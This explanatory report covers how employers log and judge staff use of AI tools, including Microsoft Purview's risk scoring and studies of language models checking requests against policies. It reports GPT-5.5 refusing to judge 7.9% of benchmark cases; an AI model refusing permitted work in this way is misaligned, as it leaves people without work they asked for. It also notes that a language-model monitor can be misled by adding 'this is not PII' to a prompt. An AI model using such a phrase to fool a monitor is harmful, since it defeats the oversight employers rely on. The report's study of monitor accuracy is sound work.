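# Using AI to monitor whether staff follow rules on AI use

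## How employers record and judge staff use of AI

Many organisations now have an AI use policy, which sets out in writing which AI tools staff may use, for what, and with which data. Some also run software to check that staff follow these rules. In this report, a monitor is any automated system that examines records of AI use and flags possible breaches. Most monitors developed from data loss prevention (DLP), an older kind of security software that detects, and sometimes blocks, sensitive data leaving an organisation's control. Some monitors still only search for fixed patterns, such as the format of a bank card number, while others are AI models.

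### From a pasted contract to an alert

Suppose an account manager needs the termination terms from a forty-page client contract, so she pastes it into ChatGPT in her browser and asks for a summary. Her firm sends all web traffic from work laptops through a gateway, a server between the company's computers and the internet. A protocol called TLS normally encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, but the firm has installed its own security certificate on her laptop, which lets the gateway decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before passing it on.

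*Beyond the ban* (2025), in which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes a product it sells, explains how its gateway handles a prompt that an employee sends to ChatGPT. The gateway first identifies the application, ChatGPT, and the action, sending a prompt. It extracts the prompt, ChatGPT's answer and an identifier for the conversation. Several models then sort the prompt by topic. One topic is customer data, which includes customers' names, projects and confidential business. The gateway then applies the firm's rule for that topic and the employee's user group. If sales staff may not send customer data to ChatGPT, the gateway can block the prompt, or let it through and keep a record. Security staff can search these records and use the conversation identifier to reconstruct the whole exchange. If the firm has asked for alerts, a member of the security staff gets a message.

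None of this shows that the account manager did anything wrong, since that depends on the policy. The client may have published the contract, or her firm may have bought a version of ChatGPT for this kind of work.

### What the policies require

The *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is a fairly typical example of an employer's rules on AI. Staff should use only approved AI tools on approved devices, and may enter personal, sensitive or confidential information only where the office permits it. A person should review every output unless a governance board has agreed to an exception. The policy is more lenient on disclosure. Staff should label content that is wholly or substantially AI-generated, but they need not mention AI if they have substantially edited or thoroughly reviewed the draft. Staff who break the policy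 risk discipline, up to dismissal.

Other employers have stricter rules. The UMass President's Office's *Guidelines for Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, which cover the central administration of the University of Massachusetts, forbid using public tools such as ChatGPT for any work activity. They also forbid entering confidential exchanges between lawyer and client into any AI tool, even an approved one. Under those rules, the account manager would have been in breach regardless of what she pasted.

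Newsroom policies focus more on what AI tools produce than on what staff enter into them. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compared the AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten universities. All ten newsrooms required human oversight and at least nine required disclosure, while only about half had rules on sensitive data. Only the *Financial Times* mentioned an internal register of AI use, which amounts to a record that staff keep on themselves.

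Many workplaces have no policy on AI use. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey on the use of ChatGPT at work, compared 103 participants whose organisations had a policy with 121 whose organisations had none. Monitoring in the second group's workplaces would have to rely on someone's idea of what looks risky, because there would be no written rule to apply.

### Why employers want to check

Leaked data is the most obvious reason for employers to record staff use of AI. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* describes how a temporary worker at the Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March 2025. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and held personal information on 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health details. The agency had not authorised ChatGPT, but nothing stopped the upload. The agency now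 has controls that block the upload of personal information to AI tools.

A leak also creates legal duties, and an employer without records will struggle to meet them. Illingworth (2026), in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, draws on Dutch press reports to describe a leak in the city of Eindhoven in autumn 2025. The council checked a sample of its outgoing traffic and found that staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including youth care documents and job applicants' CVs. It reported the leak to the data protection authority and banned public AI sites the same day, but it could not say how much had been uploaded. A later report put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in one month.

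*Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that conversations Dutch officials have with ChatGPT or Copilot while preparing policy may be released under the country's open-government law, and that deleting them can have legal consequences. Government organisations still lacked practical guidance in October 2026.

The remaining worry is unchecked output. Kaffee and colleagues list factual errors among the risks to employers, since a plausible falsehood under the organisation's name damages its credibility. They also answer "At present, no" to the question of whether anyone can detect use that violates a policy, particularly when staff pass off generated text as their own.

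A record made while an employee is using the tool gives an employer more evidence than the finished text does, though how much more depends on the rule. A prompt log, the stored record of what a person typed or uploaded and what the tool answered, directly shows when someone uses a banned tool or pastes in banned data. To catch a missing disclosure, someone has to compare the log with the document that went out. Human review leaves hardly any trace, because a log can show that the tool produced a summary but not whether anyone read it carefully. Monitoring therefore works far better for rules about tools and data than for rules about quality, which are the rules newsrooms care about most.

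### Four places to record use

The fullest record is usually the AI tool's own log, which links complete conversations to a named account. According to Microsoft's documentation, cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), Microsoft copies each Copilot prompt and answer into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search with Microsoft's Purview software. OpenAI's documentation for its workplace product describes similar logs. But an employer gets these logs only for accounts it controls. It has no log of what staff paste into ChatGPT from personal accounts, where a leak is a greater concern because OpenAI may train its models on that text by default. OpenAI does not do this with business accounts.

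An employer can also install a browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser and can read the page after decryption. It can capture text as someone types or pastes it, so it can conveniently show a warning before anything leaves the laptop. It can often tell a personal account from a company one. It captures nothing from desktop applications, a second browser without the extension, or a script that calls an AI model directly. It may also stop working when the chatbot's page is redesigned.

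The network gateway in the contract example covers every browser and program whose traffic passes through it. However, Cloudflare's *Monitor prompts and responses* states that the customer must switch on TLS decryption and that the gateway can show prompts only for AI applications it supports. Each chatbot packages its messages differently, so the vendor has to build a decoder for each. At launch in August 2025, Cloudflare supported four (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity) and listed storage of uploaded files as future work. For other chatbots, a gateway can typically still record that someone visited the site and how much data they sent.

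Software on the computer itself reaches furthest into the employee's work. It can register that she opened the contract, copied its text and switched to a browser window. It can also detect an AI model that runs entirely on the laptop and sends nothing over the network, which a gateway would never pick up. What it produces is often a list of events, though, with little of the conversation in it: the copying appears, the chatbot's answer may not. And because the same software can record much that has nothing to do with AI, it is also the most intrusive of these options. (Where staff use AI agents, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, the record to examine is an audit trail of those actions more than a log of prompts.)

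Even all four combined miss AI use on devices the employer does not manage. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Three participants used it anyway, on a personal laptop rather than their corporate devices, because they expected to work more slowly without it and feared for their jobs. Such unapproved use is usually called shadow AI. A handful of interviews cannot show how common it is, but they do show that a log with no violations is weak evidence of compliance, and weaker still under a total ban.

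### Four ways to judge a record

The cheapest method is pattern matching, in which software searches the text for fixed formats, listed words such as clients' names, or passages copied from a document the employer has registered as secret. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged something. It would catch the pasted contract if the client's name were on the list, but not if the account manager had replaced the name with "the supplier". It would also flag a harmless question about the same client's press release.

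A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign items to categories, such as "contains client data", without relying on exact words. It typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone must set the score at which the system flags a prompt. Lowering this threshold catches more breaches but raises more false alarms. Whether a prompt breaks a rule can also depend on who sent it. Cloudflare gives the example of a rule that lets human resources staff ask a chatbot for personal information, for instance in planning pay, but stops other employees from doing so. The classifier identifies the topic, and the system applies the rule for the user's group.

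Alternatively, an employer can give a general language model the policy and the prompt and ask whether the prompt breaks the policy. This is the only method that works from the rule as people wrote it, including its exceptions, and the model can give a reason for its answer. But the model still lacks facts outside the text. If an employee pastes in a contract, for example, the text won't show whether the client consented or whether a board approved this use last month. The wording of the prompt can also affect the verdict. Cloudflare, which uses a general language model to sort prompts by topic, concedes that the model could misclassify a customer's home address if it is followed by the words "this is not PII" (personally identifiable information). An employee who knows about the monitor could add such a sentence on purpose.

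A risk score rates an employee rather than a single prompt. The system adds up signals over days or weeks and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. In an invented example, a firm counts 20 points for using an unapproved chatbot, 30 for downloading far more files than usual and 25 for having handed in notice, with an alert at 70. An account manager who does all three scores 75 and triggers an alert. A colleague who only uses the chatbot scores 20 and does not, even if both pasted in the same contract. The method can pick up a pattern that no single prompt reveals, but it treats lawful acts, such as resigning, as grounds for suspicion.

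### What follows a flag

The mildest response is only to log the event, without alerting the employee, so that the employer has a record to consult if something goes wrong. A warning on the screen lets the employee reconsider. A block prevents the leak but also stops any legitimate work that the monitor has misjudged. The system can also refer the case to a person, who reads the exchange and decides whether it was a breach.

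Whether employers warn staff or discipline them should depend on why staff break the rules. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a law firm's note on the Eindhoven leak, attributes the rule-breaking to ignorance and convenience, not malice. If that is typical, a warning when someone pastes data into an AI tool should prevent many breaches, more than a disciplinary file opened weeks later would. A warning does little to stop someone who means to take the client list to a competitor.

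### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor examines 100 prompts, of which 10 really break a rule. The numbers are invented.

| | Breaks a rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of examined items that break a rule, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of breaches that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are breaches, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

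More than half of the alerts in this example are wrong, although a buyer who hears "80% recall, 10% false positives" may expect most to be right. Precision drops further when breaches are rarer. It is easier to measure than recall, because an employer only has to review the 17 flagged prompts. To measure recall, someone also has to read the other 83, or a decent sample of them, to find breaches the monitor missed. Even then, the recall figure covers only recorded prompts, so it leaves out anything staff typed on their own laptops.

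### Three questions for the cases

The first thing to ask about any of these monitoring systems is how many real breaches it catches and how many innocent people it flags.

Monitoring may also change how staff use AI. The account manager may stop pasting contracts, as her employer hopes, or she may switch to using AI on her own phone. She may also give up uses that the policy allows because she believes someone is watching, which researchers call a chilling effect.

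Someone also needs to check the monitor and the people who run it. Employers check AI use because AI systems and the people who use them make mistakes, and a monitor that relies on a language model can make the same kinds of mistake. The staff who run the monitor can read what their colleagues typed. Cloudflare encrypts its prompt logs with a key that the customer supplies, so Cloudflare cannot read them, but whoever holds the matching key at the employer can.

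## Microsoft Purview: logging prompts and scoring staff for risk

Microsoft Purview is a group of tools that employers use to protect, search and delete the data in their Microsoft accounts. One of these tools, Insider Risk Management, gives individual employees a risk score, which can now draw on what they type into AI tools. Purview can record AI use in all four places, from the AI tool's own log to software on the laptop, and combine those records with personnel data.

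### What Purview records

Purview keeps two records of each exchange with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The first is an entry in the organisation's audit log, which is on by default. According to Microsoft, an entry shows who used Copilot, when, in which application, and which files Copilot opened to write its answer. It also shows whether Microsoft's software detected a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safety rules. The entry holds identifiers for the prompt and answer, but not their text. The second record is that text, stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Both records depend on Copilot working as described, which it did not always do in 2025 and 2026.

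Purview's coverage is fullest for Microsoft's own Copilot, and other chatbots take more setting up. Microsoft distinguishes business products that an employer connects to its own systems, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, from consumer services such as Gemini and the ordinary ChatGPT, which Purview detects through browser activity. To store prompts and answers from consumer services, the employer has to create a "collection policy" that captures content. Microsoft's *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* warns that this may affect staff's expectations of privacy. Microsoft also charges by the record for audit logs of non-Microsoft AI tools, whereas Copilot's logs cost nothing extra.

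OpenAI and Anthropic let compliance software fetch business customers' records through an API, an interface between programs. Purview supports ChatGPT Enterprise much more fully than Claude Enterprise, according to calebamcdowell's Substack post *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*. Staff with access to Purview can read Claude prompts and answers and see who is using Claude, but they cannot set a retention period for conversations, place them on legal hold or scan them for sensitive data. Anthropic's API also leaves out the text of prompts and answers for Claude Platform, its service for developers, so a firm that builds an internal assistant on that service would have to log the conversations itself.

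### How long the text lasts

Employers choose how long Purview keeps prompts and answers, and can keep them forever. Deleting a chat does not shorten that period. In Microsoft's example, an employee under a 30-day retention policy deletes a Copilot prompt after ten days. The prompt moves to a second hidden folder, where compliance staff can still search for it. Microsoft permanently deletes it only after the 30 days are up, usually within another week or so.

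Purview can also keep prompts longer than the period an employer sets. If an employer tells it to delete prompts after one day, the process can take 16 days. A legal hold stops deletion. When someone leaves and the employer deletes their account, any messages under a retention policy remain searchable in an inactive mailbox.

### What the detectors look for

Purview uses several kinds of detector to check the text of prompts and answers. "Sensitive information types" work mostly by pattern matching, and trained classifiers cover content without a fixed format. Two more detectors come from Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service. Prompt Shields checks for jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to make a model misbehave), and the other checks for protected material, such as copyrighted text.

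An employer can also add classifiers from Communication Compliance, a Purview tool that checks staff messages for harassment, threats and similar misconduct. Microsoft presents the classifiers as a way to detect signs of stress at work, including "emotional outbursts" and "failure to take criticism". Once added, they cover Copilot prompts as well as email and Teams chats, so if an employee vents about a manager to Copilot, the prompt may be scanned for anger.

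These built-in detectors look for content that Microsoft or the employer has classed as sensitive or harmful. None is based on the employer's written AI use policy, so a person still has to check whether the policy allowed the flagged content.

### The Risky AI usage template

Insider Risk Management comes with templates, ready-made sets of conditions from which an employer builds its own monitoring. The one called Risky AI usage has three main kinds of indicator, meaning activity that can raise an employee's score:

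- prompts that contain sensitive information or show risky intent, such as an attempted prompt injection
- AI answers that contain sensitive information
- visits to generative AI websites

The second kind can count against an employee who did nothing unusual. For example, an employee may ask an ordinary question about budgets, and Copilot may draw on a salary file that the employer failed to restrict.

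To record visits to AI sites, the employer must install Microsoft's extension in Edge or Chrome. All indicators are off until an administrator selects them. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM528978* describes an option to raise alerts only for content the employer has marked as a priority, which should reduce the number of trivial alerts.

A policy starts scoring an employee only after a triggering event, such as a resignation date, brings them into its scope. Microsoft's *MC1102774* (2025) announced that activity in AI apps could also be a trigger, with general release planned for late September 2025. With that setting, a single risky prompt can both start the scoring and count towards the score. The trigger only partly limits monitoring, because an employer that turns on Purview's analytics gets a risk severity and an activity summary even for users outside any policy.

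Microsoft's description of its Risky AI usage template hardly changed between July 2025 and May 2026. The main new template was Risky Agents, which monitors AI agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry. Microsoft applies this template to all organisations by default.

### From events to a personal score

Once an employee is in scope, Purview counts their events each day. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employer sets thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 events a day for activity in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Fewer than 10 events barely affect the score, while 30 or more tend to produce a high-severity alert. The employer can also have Purview compare the day's activity with what is usual for that employee.

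Several "boosters" can then raise the score. One applies to people with an earlier confirmed violation. Another applies to "potential high impact" users, whom Purview identifies by their seniority, the number of people who report to them, their administrative powers and how much sensitive material they handle. So a department head may score higher than an assistant who sent the same prompts. Microsoft names these factors but does not give the formula that combines them.

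An employer can use DLP rules to stop Copilot from processing prompts that contain sensitive data, and can count DLP alerts toward an employee's risk score. But alerts from rules that apply only to Copilot are excluded, which Microsoft says is by design. Prompts affect the score through the AI indicators instead.

### How a score tightens access

On their own, these policies only detect risky activity. For the score to change what employees can do, the employer has to turn on Adaptive Protection, which assigns them a risk level of Minor, Moderate or Elevated. According to Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, the quick setup bases these levels on a general data-leak policy. To make prompts count towards the level, an employer can choose a Risky AI usage policy instead.

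In the quick setup, an employee reaches the Elevated risk level after three high-severity sequences of suspicious actions, such as downloading files and then sending them out. Other settings assign the level after a single high-severity alert. DLP rules can then block that person from sharing sensitive data by email, in Teams or from a laptop, while colleagues at lower levels see a warning or nothing. A separate access rule can lock the person out of Office 365 applications. Purview also keeps for 120 days anything an Elevated user deletes from Microsoft's mail and file services. The quick setup starts its blocking rules in test mode, so they don't stop anyone until an administrator decides to enforce them.

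A risk level lasts seven days by default, but an employer can set it to last from five to 30 days. It normally ends sooner if a reviewer dismisses the alert, but restarts if the employee meets the conditions again.

Purview can restrict an employee before anyone has read the alert. An employer can instead require a reviewer to confirm the alert first. Microsoft suggests this to administrators who find that too many people have a risk level, but it also protects staff from being restricted because of a false alarm. However, waiting for a review delays the restriction, which could give an employee time to copy the client list.

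### Adding resignations and poor reviews

Other templates start from personnel records. An employer can connect its human resources system to Purview and import resignation dates, poor reviews, performance improvement plans and changes in job level.

| Template | What starts the scoring | What Purview then looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft by departing users | Resignation or termination date, or deletion of the account | Downloading, printing or copying files to personal storage |
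| Data leaks by risky users | Poor review, performance plan, job-level change, or threatening, harassing or discriminatory messages | Downloading files or copying them to personal storage |
| Security policy violations by departing users | Resignation or termination date, or deletion of the account | Installing harmful software or disabling security features |
| Security policy violations by risky users | Same personnel events and messages as for data leaks by risky users | Installing harmful software or disabling security features |

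The Risky AI usage template can also use personnel data to bring people into scope after events such as a demotion or a poor review. Microsoft's setup instructions call these signals "disgruntlement indicators". Microsoft reasons that stress leads some people to behave in ways they normally would not, though the company accepts that most do not respond maliciously.

Narrowing the search like this can make flags more accurate. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking data, fewer than 1% of the people flagged by the invented monitor, with its 80% recall and 10% false positive rate, would be leakers. If the monitor examines only departing employees, and one in 100 of them is leaking, the figure rises to about 7%. More than nine in ten of the departing employees it flags would still be innocent.

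The case for raising someone's risk score is stronger after a resignation than after a poor review. Someone who is leaving for a competitor has an obvious use for client data, and the risky period has an end date. The link between a poor review and a leak is much weaker, and Microsoft gives no figures for either.

Prompts make the combination more intrusive because they reveal more than a list of downloads. An employee with a poor review might ask Copilot how to appeal against it, or mention an illness that affected her work. If the review has brought her into scope and the prompt sets off a detector, an analyst may read the exchange. Closer scrutiny also tends to find more violations, and a confirmed violation raises later scores, so an early suspicion can lead to findings that appear to justify it. European law limits employers' use of this kind of scoring.

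### One employee's week

Suppose the account manager from the contract example has resigned. Suppose too that her firm has set up a Risky AI usage policy with resignation as a trigger, and has turned on Adaptive Protection with a high-severity alert as the condition for the Elevated risk level.

On Monday, human resources uploads her leaving date, which brings her into scope. On Tuesday, she writes handover notes for her successor and asks Copilot to summarise 14 client contracts, one after another. Several prompts and answers contain bank details, so Purview counts both the risky prompts and the sensitive answers. She usually sends two or three prompts a day, so the unusual volume raises her score further. Purview issues a high-severity alert and moves her to Elevated. When she tries to email the notes to her successor, a DLP rule blocks the message.

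On Thursday, an analyst opens the alert and sees a pseudonym, a timeline of activity and the prompts, most of which contain the words "handover notes". The analyst can dismiss the alert, open a case to investigate further or, if the breach looks accidental, send a standard reminder. Here the analyst dismisses it, and the employee's risk level resets. Every detector worked correctly, since the prompts did contain bank details, but the employee still lost two days because the system had no record of why she was using them.

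Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management* requires customers to acknowledge that they must fully investigate an employee's conduct themselves and must not rely on Purview's findings alone.

### Who can see the name

By default, Insider Risk Management replaces names with pseudonyms. In Microsoft's example, Grace Taylor becomes AnonIS8-988. Only members of the Insider Risk Management and Insider Risk Management Admins role groups can turn this off. The setting applies to everyone, so turning it off reveals the names of all employees with current or past policy matches.

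Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026) says that an "authorized analyst" can also deanonymise users where permitted, but doesn't specify which role this requires. heise's *Microsoft Purview*, a critical news report, presents this as a new power to unmask staff. The notice announces a narrower change, which lets analysts read prompts and answers while names stay hidden. This still weakens the pseudonym, because people often mention their clients, colleagues or job titles in prompts.

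Names also appear in related DLP alerts, access rules under Adaptive Protection, some exported alerts, file metadata and the dashboard of the Triage Agent, Microsoft's AI tool for prioritising alerts. An investigator may therefore not need anyone's permission to find out who AnonIS8-988 is.

Purview's second safeguard is to divide the work among roles. Administrators can write policies but not open alerts, and investigators can open alerts but not change policies. Analysts can review alerts and cases but cannot use the Content explorer, which holds the files and emails behind them. Auditors can see the log of what the others did. However, the Insider Risk Management group combines all these powers, and Microsoft lets an employer put all of these people in it. A small firm might well do so, and its investigators would then review the log of their own actions.

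Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about what global administrators, who control an organisation's whole Microsoft account, can do. A Microsoft privacy guide says they have no access to Insider Risk Management by default. *Get started with insider risk management* says they have the same permissions as Insider Risk Management administrators and can assign people to its role groups. If so, a global administrator could presumably take an investigator's role. The log should record what they do in that role, but that helps only if someone independent reads it.

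### No published accuracy in the documentation

Microsoft's documentation for these indicators gives no recall, precision or false positive rate for the individual detectors or the final score. An employer therefore cannot use it to estimate how many of the people Purview flags have broken a rule.

Microsoft does provide a tool for adjusting the number of alerts. It recommends thresholds based on the previous ten days of activity and shows roughly how many employees would have crossed each one. An administrator could use it to halve the alerts, but wouldn't know whether the missing half were false alarms or real leaks unless someone reviewed a sample of the prompts.

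## Can a language model tell whether a request breaks company policy?

Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for Purview's detectors, but researchers have measured how well language models do a similar job. They give a model a written policy and a request, then compare its verdict with an answer key. The better models catch most breaches but also flag some permitted requests. These false alarms matter most where breaches are rare.

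### Nine policies and 225 requests

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) presents a test based on nine policies that a technology company might set for its internal AI system. Among other things, the policies forbid users to ask for passwords or trade secrets, include executable code, or expose personal data. The test has 225 requests, 25 for each policy, all written by people. About half comply, and each of the others breaks exactly one policy.

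Many of the permitted requests are written to resemble forbidden ones. One policy bans requests for access to session cookies or session temporary files, which hold data about a user's current login. In the forbidden example, the user names a session and asks the system to find its cookies file and display part of it. In the permitted example, the user asks the system to store their own working files temporarily and delete them after two days. A search for the word "temporary" would flag the permitted request and miss the forbidden one.

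Cisneros-Velarde tested six open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers and so check a request before it goes to an outside AI provider. The smallest was Google's Gemma 3 1B, with about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with about 120 billion. The study compared four basic methods:

- **Single prompt:** the model sees all nine policies at once and names any that the request breaks.
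- **One prompt per policy:** the model answers nine separate questions.
- **Two arguments:** for each policy, the model writes one argument that the request complies and one that it does not, then reads both and decides.
- **Convincing decision:** the model also judges whether each argument is convincing. If only one is, that argument settles the verdict.

Nine variants of the last three methods reword the question. In some, the model checks whether the request is associated with the forbidden action. In others, it lists the steps that would fulfil the request and then checks them against the policy. The rest do both.

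The more elaborate methods mostly did not help, and the largest model did best with the single prompt. Separate questions give a model nine chances to raise a false alarm, and three of the smaller models flagged every request in the test when asked separate questions. Rewording both the policy and the request helped one of the three, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from zero to 53.33%.

### What 55% accuracy means

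The best accuracy in the study was 55.11%, but the scoring was strict. To get credit for detecting a breach, a model had to name the one policy that the request broke and no other. If it named a wrong policy, even alongside the right one, Cisneros-Velarde counted the result as "FN*", a type of false negative. An employer that only wants to stop forbidden requests would count it as a correct detection.

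The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of requests for three combinations of model and method.

| | gpt-oss-120B, single prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt per policy, reworded | Gemma 3 1B, two arguments, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach flagged, right policy only | 59 | 23 | 2 |
| Breach flagged, wrong policy named (FN*) | 38 | 9 | 4 |
| Breach passed | 8 | 73 | 99 |
| Permitted request passed | 65 | 97 | 118 |
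| Permitted request flagged | 55 | 23 | 2 |
| Accuracy as scored | 55.11% | 53.33% | 53.33% |

When scored only on whether it flagged requests that broke policy, gpt-oss-120B caught 97 of 105 breaches (92% recall). It also wrongly flagged 55 of 120 permitted requests that resembled breaches (a false positive rate of about 46%).

Gemma 3 1B scored 53.33% by approving nearly every request, including 99 of the 105 that broke policy. Software that approved every request without reading it would have scored the same. Cisneros-Velarde cites the small models' scores as a reason to use them, since they are cheaper to run, but Gemma's result doesn't support that. The case for Llama 3.1 8B is stronger, although it still missed about 70% of breaches.

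Results also varied greatly between policies. Cisneros-Velarde gives each policy an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. With the method that gave each model its best average, no model scored above 0.06 on the rule against exposing sensitive data, the rule that matters most for leaks. The strict scoring may explain part of this, because another policy forbids *requesting* the same kinds of data, and a model that named both policies would get no credit.

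The test is small, with only 10 to 14 breaches per policy, and it includes no leading closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The permitted requests are unusually hard, so the false positive rate would probably be lower than 46% for everyday prompts. Breaches also make up nearly half of the test, far more than an employer should expect in real use. The results contain minor errors too. The paper's description implies 119 permitted requests, but the rows above add up to 120, and a few other rows list more false alarms than there were permitted requests.

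### Stronger models and longer policies

Leading closed models do better on simple rules but still struggle when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The models had to list every safety rule that a conversation broke. At the easiest level, a policy had about 16 independent rules, and a conversation broke five or six of them on average. The next level added exceptions and conditions. The hardest level used policies rewritten around invented concepts, so that models could not rely on what they already knew.

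| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exact list of broken rules | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exact list of broken rules | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |

Exact match is a harsh standard, since one wrong rule out of six fails the whole case. Zhang and colleagues also counted individual errors. At the easiest level, GPT-5.5's wrong and missed rules came to about 10% of all the rules that it or the answer key listed, rising to 31% at the hardest level. An employer would also need the false positive rate, which neither score measures, and the test covers chatbot safety more than staff conduct. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases, and the researchers excluded those cases from its scores.

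The models made errors like those of a keyword filter. They matched words in the conversation without checking who said them or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. They also applied exceptions when a phrase only resembled the required condition. For example, if a firm allowed staff to share client data with the client's written consent, a similar error would be to approve a prompt that only mentioned consent.

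Small models can improve with training. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to judge requests against whatever policies an organisation supplies. They tested it on types of policy that were not in its training. It reached an F1 score of 0.88 for deciding whether a request broke any of the listed policies, about the same as a much larger Gemma model without that training. When they scored each policy separately, F1 was 0.90 on easy cases but only 0.64 on hard ones, where other models tended to disagree. An employer whose breaches are mostly obvious would see far better results than one whose policy depends on judgement.

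In hard cases, the answer key may also be unreliable. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tested chatbots on combinations of an organisation's policies, found that even strong annotators struggled to judge the responses. The estimated error rates depended on which AI model judged them.

### Classifiers for sensitive data

Detecting sensitive data is a narrower task than applying a whole policy, and the best published results for it are much stronger. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) gave a language model a 106-line policy in plain English and had it check prompts before they reached an AI coding assistant. The policy covered passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the monitor. The final test had 927 invented prompts, of which 368 should have been stopped. The monitor stopped 96.5% of those 368 and 3.0% of the permitted prompts.

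Those figures are for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 64.1% of breaches and wrongly stopped 14.7% of permitted prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.4% of breaches and wrongly stopped 1.8% of permitted prompts. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. They did not run a dedicated test of how easily a determined employee could evade the monitor.

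Seven of the 17 false alarms were prompts that asked about handling credentials, such as how to replace an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), but contained no actual key. Four of the 13 missed prompts contained confidential business information that nobody had marked as confidential. The client contract that the account manager pasted into ChatGPT could easily fall into that group.

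Other detectors have done much worse on business text. *SafeGPT* (2026) reports a recall of 68.2% and a false positive rate of 78.6% on scenarios from healthcare, finance and other businesses. The system flagged company terms even in harmless contexts, so only 40.5% of its alerts were correct, compared with 51.7% for simple pattern matching. Judging by these figures, the test used only about 50 prompts, so the results are rough, but they show that a more complex detector can be less precise than a list of patterns.

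Breaches are often hard to identify because the same type of data can be sensitive in one place and harmless in another. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) tested models on columns in data tables. When two models treated every column of personal data as sensitive, they found 94% and 97% of the sensitive columns, but only 49% and 57% of the columns they flagged were sensitive. Adding a second step, in which the model considered the context, reduced false alarms without causing it to miss more sensitive columns. Prompts often give less context than tables, so the improvement may be smaller for prompts.

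*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that a payments company already uses, which combines pattern rules with a trained detection model. Its accuracy varies by type of data, and the company does not promise to catch everything. Besides blocking a prompt, the gateway can mask the sensitive parts or replace them with realistic substitutes, then restore the real values in the answer. If the detector is wrong, the employee may get a slightly worse answer, which is much less harmful than a false accusation.

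### From a policy document to a classifier's instructions

Someone has to turn a policy into instructions before a model can apply it. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried to automate this at the data storage company Pure Storage. Their system reads the design documents for an AI application, extracts rules about what users may enter and what the application may answer, and sorts them into categories. It then adds examples and writes a prompt that a language model uses to classify each input or output. Security engineers review the prompt before anyone uses it.

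The method was tested on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for the security team. In the human resources example, a request to update an address is allowed, but a message that contains the address itself is blocked as personal data.

The extraction step missed many rules. OpenAI's o1, the best of the four models tested, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources application and 19.4% of those for the security application. The other three models found at most 18% for either application. A classifier cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its instructions, so an employer that skipped the human review could end up monitoring only part of its policy.

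In a separate test, Kholkar and Ahuja measured how well models applied the finished prompts, using 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. GPT-4o classified 73% of inputs correctly for human resources and 70% for security. Kholkar and Ahuja accept that this is imperfect but argue that it can serve as a first line of defence and pass unclear cases to a person. That may be reasonable for an application that handles a few hundred requests a day. Whether it is reasonable at a larger scale depends on how many of the errors are false alarms, which the paper's accuracy figures do not separate from missed breaches.

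Writing the instructions by hand may be safer and need not take long. Park and colleagues spent about 15 minutes refining their first draft after seeing which prompts the model got wrong. The same model's recall fell from 96.5% with the full policy to 60.1% with a one-line instruction.

### Consistent verdicts with inconsistent reasons

An employer may also want to know whether a model would reach the same verdict twice. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, studied this at Workday, a company that makes human resources software. The experiment used two simulated AI tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote statements of an employee's career goals. Four models each wrote texts for 80 invented employees, for a total of 320 texts. Each of the same four models then judged every text 90 times, which made 115,200 judgments. They answered yes-or-no questions based on the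 tool's instructions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or a constructive tone.

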